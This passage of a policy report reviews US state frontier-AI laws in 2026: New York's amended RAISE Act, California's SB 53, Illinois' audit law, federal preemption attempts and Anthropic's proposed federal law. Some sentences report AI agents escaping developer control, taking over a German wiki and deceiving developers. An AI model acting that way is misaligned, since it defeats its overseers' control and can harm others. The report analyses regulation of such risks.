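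At the same hearing, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly asked for stronger rules. The January date still stood as of 20 November, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). The xAI lawsuit remained a risk to that date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had warned in May that the lawsuit could delay the new law as well, and Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) described it as continuing five months later.

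### New York's frontier law before and after

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act concerns frontier models. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators had agreed to amend it. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass negotiated changes the following year. The amended text, Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law, applies from 1 January 2027.

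| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million, plus some cheaper copies | Training used more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Harm the law aims to prevent | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
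| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeated violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The most important change was the removal of the limit on releases. The original Act "would bar model releases that pose certain risks" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so the attorney general could have gone to court over a dangerous model even if its developer had fully disclosed the danger. Under the amended Act, the state can penalise a large developer for failing to report or for misleading the public about catastrophic risk, so a developer that honestly describes a serious risk and releases the model anyway may have broken no rule.

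The ban would have been hard to enforce. The developer would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable, and tests for dangerous abilities are too new to settle a dispute over that judgment. A court might have required stronger evidence than anyone could produce before an accident. But even if courts had seldom applied the ban, a company's own safety staff could have cited it when they objected to a release, and they cannot do that under the amended Act.

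The lower penalties also weaken the Act. A first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer large enough to have the full duties, so a New York fine would mainly hurt a company's reputation. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

In other respects the amendment strengthened the Act. It halved the number of casualties required for an event to count as a catastrophe and created a specialised office inside the state's financial regulator. Large developers must register with the office and pay for its work, so it does not depend entirely on the state's budget. That could protect it from the staff shortages that weakened American bank supervision and may weaken the EU's AI Office.

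Both offices that will apply New York's RAISE Act were still setting up in November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the Act and other AI safety laws. She had chosen Cristy Phillips to lead it and was hiring staff.

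### California's veto and the law that followed

New York took much of its amended text from California, where the debate over frontier models had started earlier. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the industry association CCIA, Newsom thought it was too broad and not properly based on risk.

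Legislators elsewhere learned from the veto of SB 1047 how much a governor would accept. The veto does not count as early simplification, because the bill never became law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, returned in 2025 with SB 53, a bill based on transparency. Newsom signed it, and it has applied since 1 January 2026.

SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's, and puts most of its duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. They must:

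- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 requires all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, which the RAISE Act does not. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* notes that SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophe at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

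The summaries of internal risks partly fill a gap in European law, since they cover unreleased models. The definition of an incident is much narrower. A model that escapes its developer's control counts only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the model deceived its developer outside a test in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they took over a German wiki in 2026, so the company may not have had to report the takeover in California. New York's original text was broader and would have covered a model that acted on its own initiative without injuring anyone, if the event was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

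No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. The dispute shows a weakness of laws that rely on companies' own promises. A developer with a vague framework can defend itself more easily than one with a precise framework, and SB 53 has few minimum standards to stop frameworks from becoming vaguer.

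Supporters of this approach answer that nobody yet knows which precautions to require. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market research institute AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Published frameworks and incident reports would also give legislators better evidence for stricter rules later. This is Collingridge's advice to choose decisions that are easy to correct, and it depends on legislators being willing to tighten rules as well as loosen them.

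### Illinois adds an outside check

Illinois made one such correction with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in 2026. The law is similar to those in California and New York but also requires an annual independent audit.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that New York's legislators included an outside evaluation requirement in an early version of the RAISE Act, then removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Developers in California now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. A Michigan bill would also require outside evaluation, but CSIS did not think it was close to passing.

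Illinois therefore shows that duties can grow as a type of law spreads from state to state. Its requirements may also affect the whole country, because developers generally offer the same models in every state. If auditors find a problem in a developer's safety work for Illinois, the developer can hardly leave it unfixed for customers in Texas.

The record of company audits in the United States is a good reason to want this check, although auditors there often missed problems. AI auditing also has far fewer trained people and agreed methods. An audit that only checked whether a developer had followed its own framework would do little about a framework that was too weak. If too few auditors are qualified when the first audits fall due, as happened with medical devices in Europe, developers will have a reason to ask for a delay.

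### Attempts to override the states

AI companies' main complaint about state laws is that they could face 50 different sets of rules. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country and that California and New York should not set policy for everyone else. He argued that a patchwork of costly rules would hold the United States back in its competition with China.

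The patchwork of state laws is a weaker argument against frontier laws than against laws like Colorado's. CSIS compared six state bills with international and industry rules for frontier developers. All of them required developers to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. A developer could meet most of these requirements with one set of documents. The remaining differences are a nuisance but manageable. For example, New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a developer can meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere.

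Congress has considered overriding state laws several times:

- In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.
- Later that year, supporters tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill and failed.
- In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national law that would replace state rules it considered too burdensome.

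President Trump has also acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The order criticised Colorado's Act by name, and four months later the department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Act. Although an executive order cannot cancel a state law, a lawsuit can stop a state from enforcing it. In Colorado, the case put more pressure on legislators who already wanted a change.

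Six months after the order, state legislators were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). Congress has still not passed a law to override state AI laws, so the California Act remains in force and New York's is due to start on time. The president's threat could still lead developers to delay spending on compliance, as an expected postponement could. Such a delay matters less for a published framework, which most large developers had anyway, than for an expensive annual audit.

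The administration had opposed safety rules, but its position shifted in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS reports that the White House considered requiring a government review before companies released such models. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary.

### A stricter federal law and the charge of capture

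In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much stronger federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers of frontier models would have to assess risks, let outsiders test their models and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block a dangerous training run. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

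Amodei's proposal goes well beyond any of the state laws. New York's original ban applied only to releasing a model, whereas Amodei would let the government intervene before the model exists. That would deal with dangers during training and testing, such as the escapes of summer 2026, which a rule on releases cannot prevent.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible because Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a new competitor, and companies that already do safety testing gain if the law makes their rivals pay for it too. Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had all backed Amodei's call in September for a slowdown, which can look like industry leaders agreeing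 to keep others out.

The charge that the plan favors large firms applies to some parts of it more than others. Fixed costs, such as the cost of resident evaluators, would burden smaller developers most. The waiting period would mainly restrict the leading developers, because it applies to a developer that has just built a much more capable system and wants to use it immediately. The power to block training would also affect the most advanced companies first. Congress could reduce the advantage to large firms by exempting developers below a threshold, though some companies might avoid the rules by staying under it.

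A company's financial stake in a rule is also poor evidence of whether the rule prevents harm. Carmakers that had already paid for safer designs would have gained from a requirement that rivals install them, and the designs would still have saved lives. Executives' support is equally poor evidence of whether a law will last. Musk backed the September call five months after his company sued to stop Colorado's Act.

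### Whether these laws have defenders

Public opinion favors regulation. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

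These figures help explain why the Senate rejected the federal ban so heavily and why governors keep signing frontier laws. They are weaker evidence that the duties in those laws will survive, because the polls asked about AI in general, and few voters are likely to notice if a legislature replaces a ban on dangerous releases with a duty to publish a report. Colorado's legislators repealed the duty to prevent discrimination while most Americans were uneasy about AI. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described support for the replacement as broad and bipartisan, so agreement between the parties, which usually helps a law to last, helped to end the original.

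Policy feedback theory suggests looking for groups that would lose something if a duty disappeared. Colorado's 2024 Act had few such groups, because no company had yet paid for compulsory assessments and no rejected applicant had used the Act to get a decision changed. The consumer groups that spoke in October also had other causes. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories are informed and hard to dismiss, but they have no direct stake in whether New York's maximum fine is $1 million or $10 million.

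Some newer laws may create stronger defenders. Illinois will have auditors who are paid for the yearly audit, and New York will have a developer-funded office and a group of prosecutors who specialise in AI. These people can follow technical amendments that the public would miss, and they will have case files to show legislators what a duty uncovered. Their support would make these laws more durable, but it would not prove that the laws prevent harm.
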